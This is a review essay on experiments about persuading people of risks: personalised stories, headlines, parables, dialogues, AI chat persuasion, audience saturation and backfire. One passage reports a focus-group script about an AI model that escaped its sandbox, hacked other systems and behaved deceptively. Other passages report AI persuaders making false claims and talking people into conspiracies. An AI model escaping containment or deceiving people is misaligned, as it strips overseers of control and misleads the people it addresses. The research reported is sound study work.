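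The team connects its finding to the *identifiable victim effect*, people's supposed tendency to help one identified person more readily than many anonymous ones. But Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a well-known experiment on the effect with 2,003 Americans and found no evidence that people give more to a single identified victim. Another 2024 replication, listed in FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, also found no support for the effect. Both replications studied helping rather than worry about a risk, so they don't contradict Ward's result, but they make its explanation less convincing.

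People can also become more concerned about a risk without thinking it more likely. Almost all the stories came from news reports, so nobody needed persuading that such things could happen. The exception, an invented story about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the most compelling. This is some evidence that invented stories about future dangers can work, though people already know what chemical weapons do. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that the advice would work for the risk of AI taking over, since a story specific enough to be vivid might backfire.

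### Writing oneself into the danger

In two experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues made each participant the main character of a story. In their system, the As-If Machine, the participant first answers questions about their life. Language models use the answers to describe how an event might begin for that person, predict its consequences and sketch a plot. The participant then spends six or seven minutes writing the story, while the system suggests short continuations that they can accept or ignore.

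The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. Participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment had two control groups. One read a story by an expert, about a girl cured of cancer in the first experiment and a day without satellites in the second. The other used the same writing system to write an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

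The researchers measured attitudes to policy and *psychological closeness*, meaning how concrete and personally relevant the issue felt. The table shows the advantage of the personalised stories in standard deviations.

| Topic and outcome | Compared with the ready-made story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
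| Satellite security: closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The effect on attitudes to satellite security is large for a seven-minute task. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who wrote about an attack rated the personal importance of satellite security at 83, compared with 72 for those who read the ready-made story and 69 for those who wrote about something else.

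The same figures show that the ready-made stories had little effect. Subtracting one column from the other shows that reading an expert's story raised closeness by about half a standard deviation compared with reading unrelated writing. But it raised support for satellite security by only 0.12, which could easily be due to chance, and didn't raise support for science funding at all. A communicator who can only send people a story should expect results closer to these than to those of the As-If Machine.

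Absorption in the story does not seem to explain the system's advantage. When the researchers pooled the two experiments and compared personalised with ready-made stories, closeness accounted for most of the effect on attitudes. Absorption contributed only where closeness had increased it. This is also a mediation analysis, and the researchers measured closeness, absorption and attitudes in the same session, so it can't establish the order of cause and effect.

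Participants may also have learned something new. When the researchers asked what had worked about the satellite task, about a third of the substantive answers mentioned learning how much of daily life depends on satellites, with card payments a common example. A plain argument could state that fact in one sentence. Neither control group read such an argument, so the experiments can't show whether people needed to write a story to be persuaded by that fact.

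It is uncertain why attitudes to science funding changed so much less. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer opinions about it. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years, and political ideology was a better predictor of people's views on it. However, the researchers also changed the attitude questions between the two experiments.

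*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a similar failure on climate change, another subject on which many people have firm views. American parents who read AI-written letters from the future felt more empathy for people living in 2050, but the researchers detected no change in their donations or their support for climate policies.

Familiarity with the issue reduced the As-If Machine's effect. Among people who rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 out of 7, the personalised story beat the ready-made one by 0.32 standard deviations on attitudes. Among everyone else, the two stories did equally well. For satellites, the figures were 0.68 and 0.47, a gap that could be due to chance. Familiar participants were therefore still quite persuadable on satellites, but a self-rating of 3 out of 7 was enough to count as familiar. Knowledge also seemed to matter at a Harvard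 event on AI risk, where people who already knew more changed their estimates less, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Experts might also object more to the stories' details. Of 78 substantive complaints about the satellite task, 29 were that the story was implausible. One participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Others said their story described the disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it, which is the part a satellite engineer would most want to check.

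### Headlines and forecasts

Several researchers have tested warnings about AI that are not stories. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) uses "narrative" to mean a general view of what is dangerous about AI. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and introductions from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. The three experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants, with 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US.

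In two experiments, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, proportionally about half as large, and it was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

These increases don't clearly show that people thought a catastrophe was more likely, because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A person can think AI is capable of causing a disaster without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people's answers also reflected how bad they thought the outcome would be, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

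Their main aim was to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. They found no consistent sign that it does. In one experiment, the existential headlines seemed to lower the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but in the next, larger experiment, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.11. People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these results leave open whether existential warnings distract the institutions that decide where to direct funding, expertise and regulation.

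Longer texts can also change opinions about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans to read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, readers had a less positive view of AI's effect on society. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but the questions about testing were different before and after, which may explain some of the change. The evidence on whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. No control group answered both sets of questions without reading anything about AI.

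The main part of the experiment, with another 718 people, tested a small step towards storytelling. Some texts described AI systems as if they were people who think and make decisions, and others gave the same information in more mechanical language. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. However, their comparison supports this only for wording, such as calling a system "smart", and not for stories in which the system is a character.

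The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested plain forecasts on 2,440 US adults in March 2024. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), three groups read that AI would transform work and eliminate jobs, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no forecast. The forecasts said experts expected machines to be able to replace workers in many professions, including software engineering, teaching and nursing. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

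Earlier dates did not generally make people more concerned. When the researchers combined the three forecasts, they found a modest increase in concern about losing jobs to technology, but no change in policy preferences. People's estimates of when automation would happen also barely changed. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable. This doesn't prove that the 2060 forecast increased worry more than the others did, since the difference between a significant and a non-significant result can be due to chance.

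These weak results are little evidence against expository argument. The texts reported what experts predicted but gave little of their reasoning, so sceptical readers had no strong reason to change their estimates much. People also had less reason in early 2024 than they do now to take a near date seriously. But the experiment does show that telling people a danger is close in time won't necessarily change their attitudes. The As-If Machine did change attitudes to satellites, and it showed people how the danger would affect their own day.

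### Tests by campaigners and consultants

Organisations that want the public to support AI regulation have run their own tests. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue openly for mobilising the public. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

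Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and did poorly in nearly every demographic group. One of the worst-performing messages was nearly a story, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The researchers concluded that theme mattered more than style.

This method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether they change beliefs. Someone who found all 18 convincing would still have to call some of them the least compelling, and people may prefer messages they already agree with. Jobs were the winning theme, for example, yet Menon and Zhang's forecasts of job losses did not change policy preferences. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death and have no personal experience to relate them to. Those explanations are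 plausible, but the test did not compare them with simpler ones, such as that people think extinction is unlikely.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the consultancy Engagious ran in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to a script as they heard it. The script had two versions. The July version argued that people should worry about catastrophic AI risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

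In August, the consultants replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer saw catastrophic risks as implausible fearmongering.

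This is the most favourable result for storytelling about AI catastrophe, but also the weakest evidence. Engagious had no control group and gave no figures for the size of the effect. It also changed the August script in other ways, acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising.

Even if the incident did change people's minds, the fact that it was true may have mattered more than the fact that it was told as a story. A real escape is evidence that models can escape, and under Bayes' rule anyone who had doubted this should now think it more likely. A two-sentence incident report would provide the same evidence. The July script instead asked people to trust company heads, and conservatives may have objected to those particular men. It's also unclear how much the change mattered for policy, since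 participants in July already supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

### Vividness, relevance, topic or form

Ward's experiment comes closest to isolating vividness, but her team also changed the number of victims and the kind of evidence. Ashkinaze and colleagues' results are the best evidence for personal relevance. The comparison group also read a story, so narrative form alone can't explain the 0.54 advantage on satellite security. The personal details, the act of writing or having more time to think about the subject could explain it, but the researchers did not test these separately. Hoes and Gilardi varied the topic and kept the format constant, so their results show that people respond to what a warning is about even when it contains no story.

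None of these experiments isolates the effect of narrative form. A satellite experiment could do so by asking one group to write a story about losing the signals and another to list which of their own daily activities depend on them and explain why. Both groups would then consider the same facts, in relation to their own lives, for the same length of time. Yang and Hobbs (2020), in *The Power of Stories*, made a simpler comparison by giving 804 Canadian adults information about gene editing in either a narrative or a scientific style. But they measured which foods people preferred to buy, and those preferences depend on price and taste as well as on beliefs about risk.

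The largest effect in these experiments, from the satellite task, is also one of the least likely to transfer to experts. Participants often said the task showed them a dependence they had never noticed, but an engineer who maintains timing equipment would already know about it. Members of the public who were already familiar with the subject still responded to the satellite task, but not to the one on science funding. Experts may not respond much to short plain texts either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that brief readings on AI safety had no clearly significant effect on their opinions.

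## Parables, analogies and dialogues

The story about Ines Carver is directly about satellites, whereas a parable is about something else, so readers have to work out how it relates to the danger. An analogy states the connection for them. In a written dialogue, the author guesses readers' objections and has a character raise them, while in a live conversation listeners can raise their own.

### How a parable makes its point

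To understand the story of the village that filled in its wells when the water pipe arrived, a reader has to match the pipe with navigation satellites and the wells with older ways of finding position and time. In the story, people who give up their backup suffer more when the main supply fails, and the reader then applies that relationship to satellites. The psychologist Dedre Gentner, who described this process in the 1980s, argued that a good analogy depends more on shared relationships than on shared appearances, so this one can work even though a satellite looks nothing like a water pipe.

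The match can go wrong, however. Some readers may decide that the village should never have accepted the pipe. A harbour pilot may reply that ships still carry radar, so shipping has kept its backup. And even a reader who matches everything correctly may learn nothing about the point in dispute, which is how likely a satellite failure is and whether a backup is worth the money. The parable shows only that a village without wells is in trouble if the pipe breaks, and everyone already agrees on that.

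### The sparrows and the owl

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with an unfinished fable about AI. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, decide to find an owl egg and raise an owl to help them. One sparrow asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. An elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, and that they can think about taming afterwards. Most of the flock flies off to search. The few who stay behind find it very hard to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on, and they worry that the others will return with an egg before they have solved the problem.

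| In the fable | Matching claim about AI | Supplied or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| The flock looks for an egg before anyone can tame an owl | Developers will build very capable AI before they can control it | Assumed. The behaviour of sparrows is no evidence about developers |
| A grown owl is stronger than the sparrows | Advanced AI could overpower people | Assumed, from what readers know about owls |
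| Owls eat small birds | AI will harm people unless they learn to control it | Assumed, again from what readers know about owls |
| Taming is hard to work out without an owl | Control is hard to work out in advance | Partly supplied. The fable gives a reason, but AI researchers can practise on weaker systems |
| Leaving the taming until later could be fatal | Postponing research on control could be fatal | Supplied, if one accepts the other claims |

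The sparrows' plan to get an owl first and then learn to train it is frightening only because readers already know that owls eat sparrows. Most families who get a puppy follow the same plan, and it usually turns out fine. The experts' disagreement is about whether AI is more like an owl or a puppy.

The fable does make one good argument, which is that "we'll deal with it afterwards" is a bad plan if the solution takes a long time and the danger arrives all at once. Someone who had never noticed this could reasonably become more worried. An AI researcher who has heard the argument many times would learn nothing new from the sparrows, and would probably go straight to the assumed premises. They might ask, for example, whether lessons from today's systems will carry over to much stronger ones. (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also used parables in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone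 Dies*, which got mixed reviews.)

### An analogy tested against an explanation

*Explaining seasonality increases perceived effectiveness of influenza vaccination* reports a test of an analogy whose meaning the researchers explained to readers. They recruited 1,554 unvaccinated adults through a German online panel and showed all of them a table of the vaccine's benefits and side effects. One group saw only the table. A second also read a 275-word explanation of why the vaccine changes every year and how it works. A third read a 501-word story about Bernd, a bank guard who prepares for a robbery by studying "wanted" pictures, which put him on alert even if they don't look exactly like the robber. The researchers then explained within the story that the robbers stand for flu viruses, Bernd for the immune system, and the pictures for the pieces of virus in a vaccine.

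People who read either text rated the vaccine's effectiveness at 4.94 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.73 for those who saw only the table (*d* = 0.16). Ratings did not differ significantly between the two texts, which readers found about equally convincing and interesting.

The plain explanation taught people more. Its readers answered 66% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 62% for Bernd's readers and 60% for those who saw only the table. Bernd's readers did no better than people who had read no explanation on the question of how the vaccine works, which the "wanted" pictures were supposed to explain. The researchers suggest that opening with a story made the text less coherent or distracted readers from the science. The analogy changed a belief about as much as the explanation did, but it took nearly twice as many words and left readers understanding less of the reasons.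 Experts would probably mind that more than the public would, since they have to defend their beliefs to colleagues.

Two meta-analyses have found that metaphor, which is related to analogy but shorter, is slightly more persuasive than literal language. Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard reported an *r* of about .07, or a *d* of about 0.14, in 2002, and Stephanie Van Stee also found a small advantage in 2018. These results suggest that a well-chosen comparison can help a little, but they provide little evidence about a parable of several pages whose readers must find the meaning themselves.

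### Written dialogues

A written dialogue can answer an objection just as the reader thinks of it. If a character says "But surely the ship has radar", a harbour pilot who was thinking the same thing will want to see the reply. If nobody mentions radar, or the sceptic gives up after one weak question, the pilot may conclude that the author has no good answer. Galileo got into trouble in 1632 by giving one of the Pope's favourite arguments to Simplicio, the least impressive speaker in his dialogue about whether the Earth moves.

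Some evidence suggests that people learn well from watching others talk. Michelene Chi and colleagues reported in 2017 that students learned more from videos of a tutor working with a student than from videos of a tutor lecturing. One possible reason is that viewers see the student make mistakes and correct them. But the viewers were students, and the researchers measured how much they learned, not whether their beliefs changed.

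*Two-sided messages* include arguments against their own conclusion. In 1999, Daniel O'Keefe pooled the experiments comparing them with one-sided messages. Outside advertising, two-sided messages were somewhat more persuasive if they answered the opposing arguments, and somewhat less persuasive if they didn't. The differences were small, but they suggest that a dialogue should answer the objections its sceptical character raises, since leaving them unanswered could make it less persuasive.

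An ordinary essay can answer objections too, so this advantage doesn't depend on characters. The average results may also mislead a communicator who faces an objection they can't answer. Leaving it out might work on people who would never have thought of it, but a specialist will think of it and notice that it is missing. None of these experiments tested whether an invented dialogue changes experts' beliefs about a risk, so recommending one for that purpose is guesswork.

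### Conversation compared with a written message

In a live conversation, a persuader can hear the other person's objections instead of guessing them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat in which the AI tried to persuade them. The experiments therefore measured attitudes among members of the public rather than the beliefs of experts.

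Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same AI. The message from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved attitudes by 6.1 points compared with the control group, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the corresponding figures were 6.9 and 3.6 points. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so people who had one spent more time on the issue and met more arguments. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much of the extra change came from being able to reply and how much from hearing more.

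The GPT-4o conversation's lead also didn't last. A month later, the conversation still had an effect of 3.2 points, and the written message 3.0. If a specialist reads a good short text, their views a month later might have changed nearly as much as they would have after a conversation.

### Stories and facts in conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly gave the AI one of eight instructions. The basic one told it to be as persuasive as possible. The storytelling instruction told it to share personal experiences and build compelling narratives. "Deep canvassing" told it to draw out the other person's views before making any argument, and "moral reframing" told it to appeal to their core values. The table shows how much each instruction changed the effect of the conversation, averaged over the experiments, and how many checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation in the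 third experiment.

| Instruction | Effect compared with the basic instruction (points) | Factual claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | 2.1 |
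| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | 2.4 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 4.3 |

Storytelling persuaded people, but it gave the AI no advantage over the basic instruction, which moved them by about 8.3 points. The estimate is fairly precise, so storytelling probably raised or lowered the effect by less than half a point.

Facts may have persuaded people more than stories did mostly because they carried more information. Across the instructions, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the third experiment, the AI made about 15 more claims when told to give facts than when told to tell stories, which would predict a gap of about 4.5 points. The actual gap was 3.6. A story with as many facts might have persuaded just as well, although it might no longer have read as a story. But the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion, since the AI made 12 claims per conversation when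 it tried to show that other people agreed, and gained nothing.

This was also an odd test of storytelling, because an AI has no personal experiences to share. Hackenburg and colleagues had told participants that they might be talking to an AI, so some may have discounted its anecdotes.

The AI was less accurate when told to pack its arguments with facts. Overall, 81% of its claims were mostly accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the figure was 62% with that instruction and 78% with another. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly. The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people, since one model that the researchers told to make facts up made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

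The trade-off should be worse with experts, because a specialist who hears 25 claims about their own field and knows that several are wrong has good reason to distrust the rest.

### AI against expert persuaders

Human storytellers, unlike AI, have experiences to share. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The experts were the persuaders, and the people they tried to persuade were again members of the public. On the same kind of 100-point scale, AI still beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9.

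In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This is weaker evidence than the 2025 result, because the persuaders chose their own approach and the researchers grouped three approaches together. Still, it doesn't suggest that human stories have an advantage that AI stories lack.

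The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had had eight hours of coaching. The average number of claims predicted very well how persuasive each group was, human or AI.

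Participants were bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people thought the persuader had made things up (*r* = .05). The AI's persuasive advantage over humans was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

These effects faded too. In a follow-up survey after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Nobody knows whether a specialist who kept working on the subject would forget as much.

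A final experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. So facts can get people to act as well as agree, at least when they are giving no more than £1. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

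### Conspiracy believers and climate sceptics

Most of these experiments measured attitudes to policies, but *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) measured a factual belief. American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). An AI then argued against the theory for three rounds, or about eight minutes, while a control group talked to the AI about something else. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

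*Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper after Costello and colleagues found inconsistencies in their data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026, the researchers published corrected data covering 2,044 believers, and the reduction in belief was still about 20%.

The AI seems to have persuaded people mainly through evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested different explanations for the effect. The only change that substantially weakened it was telling the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments, so a friendly, patient conversation was apparently not enough on its own.

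Costello and colleagues argue that standard rebuttals fail because committed believers often know a lot about their theory and each has different evidence for it. Experts who doubt a technical risk may also each have a different objection, and a conversation can address the one that matters. But experts' objections are more likely to be good, so a conversation between two specialists should sometimes leave the person giving the warning less worried.

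An AI can also look up and present plenty of evidence against most conspiracy theories, but there is no comparable evidence about a danger that has never happened. Nor does persuading people show that a claim is true, since *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that AI can also persuade people of false claims. Even when people drop a false belief, they may not become better at judging the next one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found no lasting improvement in the ability to tell true from false.

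*Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) reports that conversations with ChatGPT have also reduced scepticism about climate change. In its own experiment on 1,201 people already concerned about the climate, talking with a personalised AI corrected some mistakes about which actions help most and increased intentions to take effective ones. A short conversation can therefore help even people who accept the main claim but have some details wrong, as many experts may outside their own speciality.

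### Exchanging personal stories

The best evidence that stories can beat arguments in conversation comes from experiments on prejudice. In 2020, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, some canvassers only gave arguments. Others gave the same arguments and also told a personal story and invited the voter to tell one, without judging what they said. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, but adding the exchange of stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months, though the effect was small (*d* of about 0.08).

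This seems to contradict the AI experiments, in which facts did best and deep canvassing, an approach related to Kalla and Broockman's, did worst. One reason may be that an AI can't offer a story of its own in return. The researchers also compared the AI's strategies right after the conversation, whereas the strength of the canvassers' method was that its small effect lasted. The subject probably matters most, since in Rahmani and colleagues' meta-analysis stories also appeared to have a larger effect on prejudice than on other subjects.

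The canvassers' method combined listening with storytelling, so it isn't clear which part worked. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper cites a later experiment in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. The stories may therefore have mattered more than the listening.

Specialists have relevant stories to exchange, such as accounts of near misses. A grid engineer who hears about a colleague's near miss and then remembers one of their own has two real pieces of evidence that may never have appeared in a report. That could justify a higher estimate of the risk, if the engineer also counts the years when nothing went wrong.

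## Audiences that know the argument already, and audiences that reject it

A satellite engineer may raise her estimate of the risk of losing navigation signals from 1% to 3% after first hearing a talk on the subject. If her fourth such talk gives the same reasons, her estimate should stay at 3%, because she has already counted them. The speaker could mistake this for stubbornness. An audience has reached *saturation* when it already knows the message, so repeating it changes little.

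A survey can show a flat result, or a worse one, for other reasons too.

| Explanation | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | People have already taken these reasons into account | New reasons change their minds, but the old ones don't |
| Ceiling | People had already picked the highest answer, so the scale can't record any further change | A scale with more room shows a change |
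| Message fatigue | People are tired of the subject and stop paying attention | Responses weaken with each exposure, even to new reasons |
| Backfire | Belief moves away from what the message argues | People who got the message end up further from it than a control group |

A saturated specialist needs a reason she hasn't heard, while a tired one may need a rest from the subject.

### A public event at Harvard

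In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

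*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports Kestin and Soares's surveys of the audience before and after the event. People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

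| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Saturation would produce this pattern. A ceiling doesn't explain it, because people who knew the argument well didn't start with noticeably higher estimates than newcomers. A ceiling did limit answers to another question, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the event, 73% had already chosen "strongly agree", the highest answer, so only 27% could move up. Afterwards, 85% chose it.

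The evidence about experts is thin, though. "Expert level" was the top answer to a question about how much people had heard or read about the argument, so those who chose it may not have professional training in AI. Even if 22% of such people would normally move up, as in the group that had heard a great deal, a sample of ten would include none who did about 8% of the time. The two people moving down could also easily be chance. Some of the ranges were 20 points wide, so a small change of mind could easily go unrecorded.

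The researchers also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind might decide that they had known little beforehand, which would produce some of the same pattern.

The audience was also not typical. People had chosen to attend, and their median estimate beforehand was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. There was no control group, so some of the rise could come from answering the same question twice or from wanting to agree with the speaker. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study.

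The event consisted mainly of argument, so it can't show whether a story would have changed the experts' beliefs more. Some results suggest that informed audiences are harder to persuade. The As-If Machine lost its advantage among people familiar with science funding, and sceptical forecasters who debated AI risk at length hardly changed their estimates.

### When people also see the counterarguments

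Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the argument that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to interpret human goals.

A rougher poll suggests that counterarguments can matter a lot. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four surveys of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

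The pollsters first listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. They removed the counterarguments for the main survey of 500 people, in which 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

The fall in the first case is unlikely to be due to chance. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to move up or down, a split this uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. The rise in the main survey is less certain, since it comes from roughly 100 people moving up and 75 moving down. The pollsters also compared separate rounds of the survey, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed.

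The fall also isn't a backfire, because the participants had read reasons against the claim as well as for it. The pollsters left those objections unanswered, which O'Keefe found makes a message somewhat less persuasive.

One of the eleven arguments was a control, claiming only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was the third worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts found that it looked much like the others overall. Some of the 1.3-point rise may therefore be unrelated to the reasons people read. The Harvard survey had no such control, so nobody can estimate how much of its larger rise was also unrelated to the reasons given.

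The least effective argument for raising estimates was an appeal to expert opinion, which held that experts put substantial credence, for example 5%, on human extinction. But participants' estimates started at a median of 11% and an average of 24%. As one commenter on the poll pointed out, people may have adjusted their answers towards the experts' figure. Someone who believes 11% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower their estimate. The argument then appears ineffective in the data, even though the person accepted it.

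### Hearing the same warning again

Researchers measure message fatigue by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "Messages about COVID-19 are all beginning to sound the same to me." This example comes from *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value*, a study on monitoring wastewater for the virus. People might agree because they are tired of the messages or because they have learned everything the messages contain, so such questionnaires partly measure saturation.

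A few repetitions seem to do more good than harm. In *Fanning the flames or burning out?* (2023), people saw messages about climate change every day for a week. Their fear and their intention to act rose at first and levelled off after about six exposures, while the issue kept becoming more important to them personally. The effects were small, and more threatening messages produced the same pattern as less threatening ones. Fatigue should eventually make the responses fall, so the levelling off looks more like saturation.

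Repeating a message can also make its effect last longer without making it larger. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people who received either one or three persuasive messages about climate change. Three messages persuaded people no more than one did, but a week later, 83% of the effect of three messages remained, compared with 32% of the effect of one. After eight weeks the difference had disappeared, and only 6 to 8% of people were still persuaded.

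People who dislike a message may tire of it faster. So and Song, in *Two faces of message repetition*, repeatedly showed 845 people messages about limiting climate change. People who already favoured limiting it found the messages easier to process and less tiring each time, and were more persuaded, while the opposite was true on all three counts for people who opposed it. Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* advises communicators to repeat a message to people who agree with it and find a new strategy for the rest. That advice may be too strong, since the study of 2,588 people found no backlash and no difference between political parties.

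Repeating a short claim can increase belief in it even among people who disagree with it. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found this effect among the strongest supporters of climate science. A single sentence among many probably irritates people less than a whole message that asks them to do something.

Findings from the pandemic are more tentative. In *‘Cough and sneeze into your elbow’*, a field study of messages about respiratory viruses, men's intentions to follow the advice were highest after one or two exposures, while women's were higher after more. Dutch participants thought COVID-19 and flu were riskiest after one to four exposures, and participants with a non-Western migration background thought so after five or more. The researchers cautiously suggest that no single number of repetitions is right for everyone.

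A story might suit a tired audience better than a long argument. *Sepsis brought him to his knees*, a study meant to guide a public campaign in Canada, notes that fatigue generally increases when messages are dense and overly elaborate. This creates a dilemma with experts, because the dense parts of an argument may be the only parts they haven't heard.

### How common backfire is

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler described the "backfire effect" in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They proposed that people who encounter an unwelcome fact may argue against it so vigorously that they end up with more reasons in mind for their original belief than they had before.

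In their first experiment, 130 students read a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. For some of them, the article added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read this correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not.

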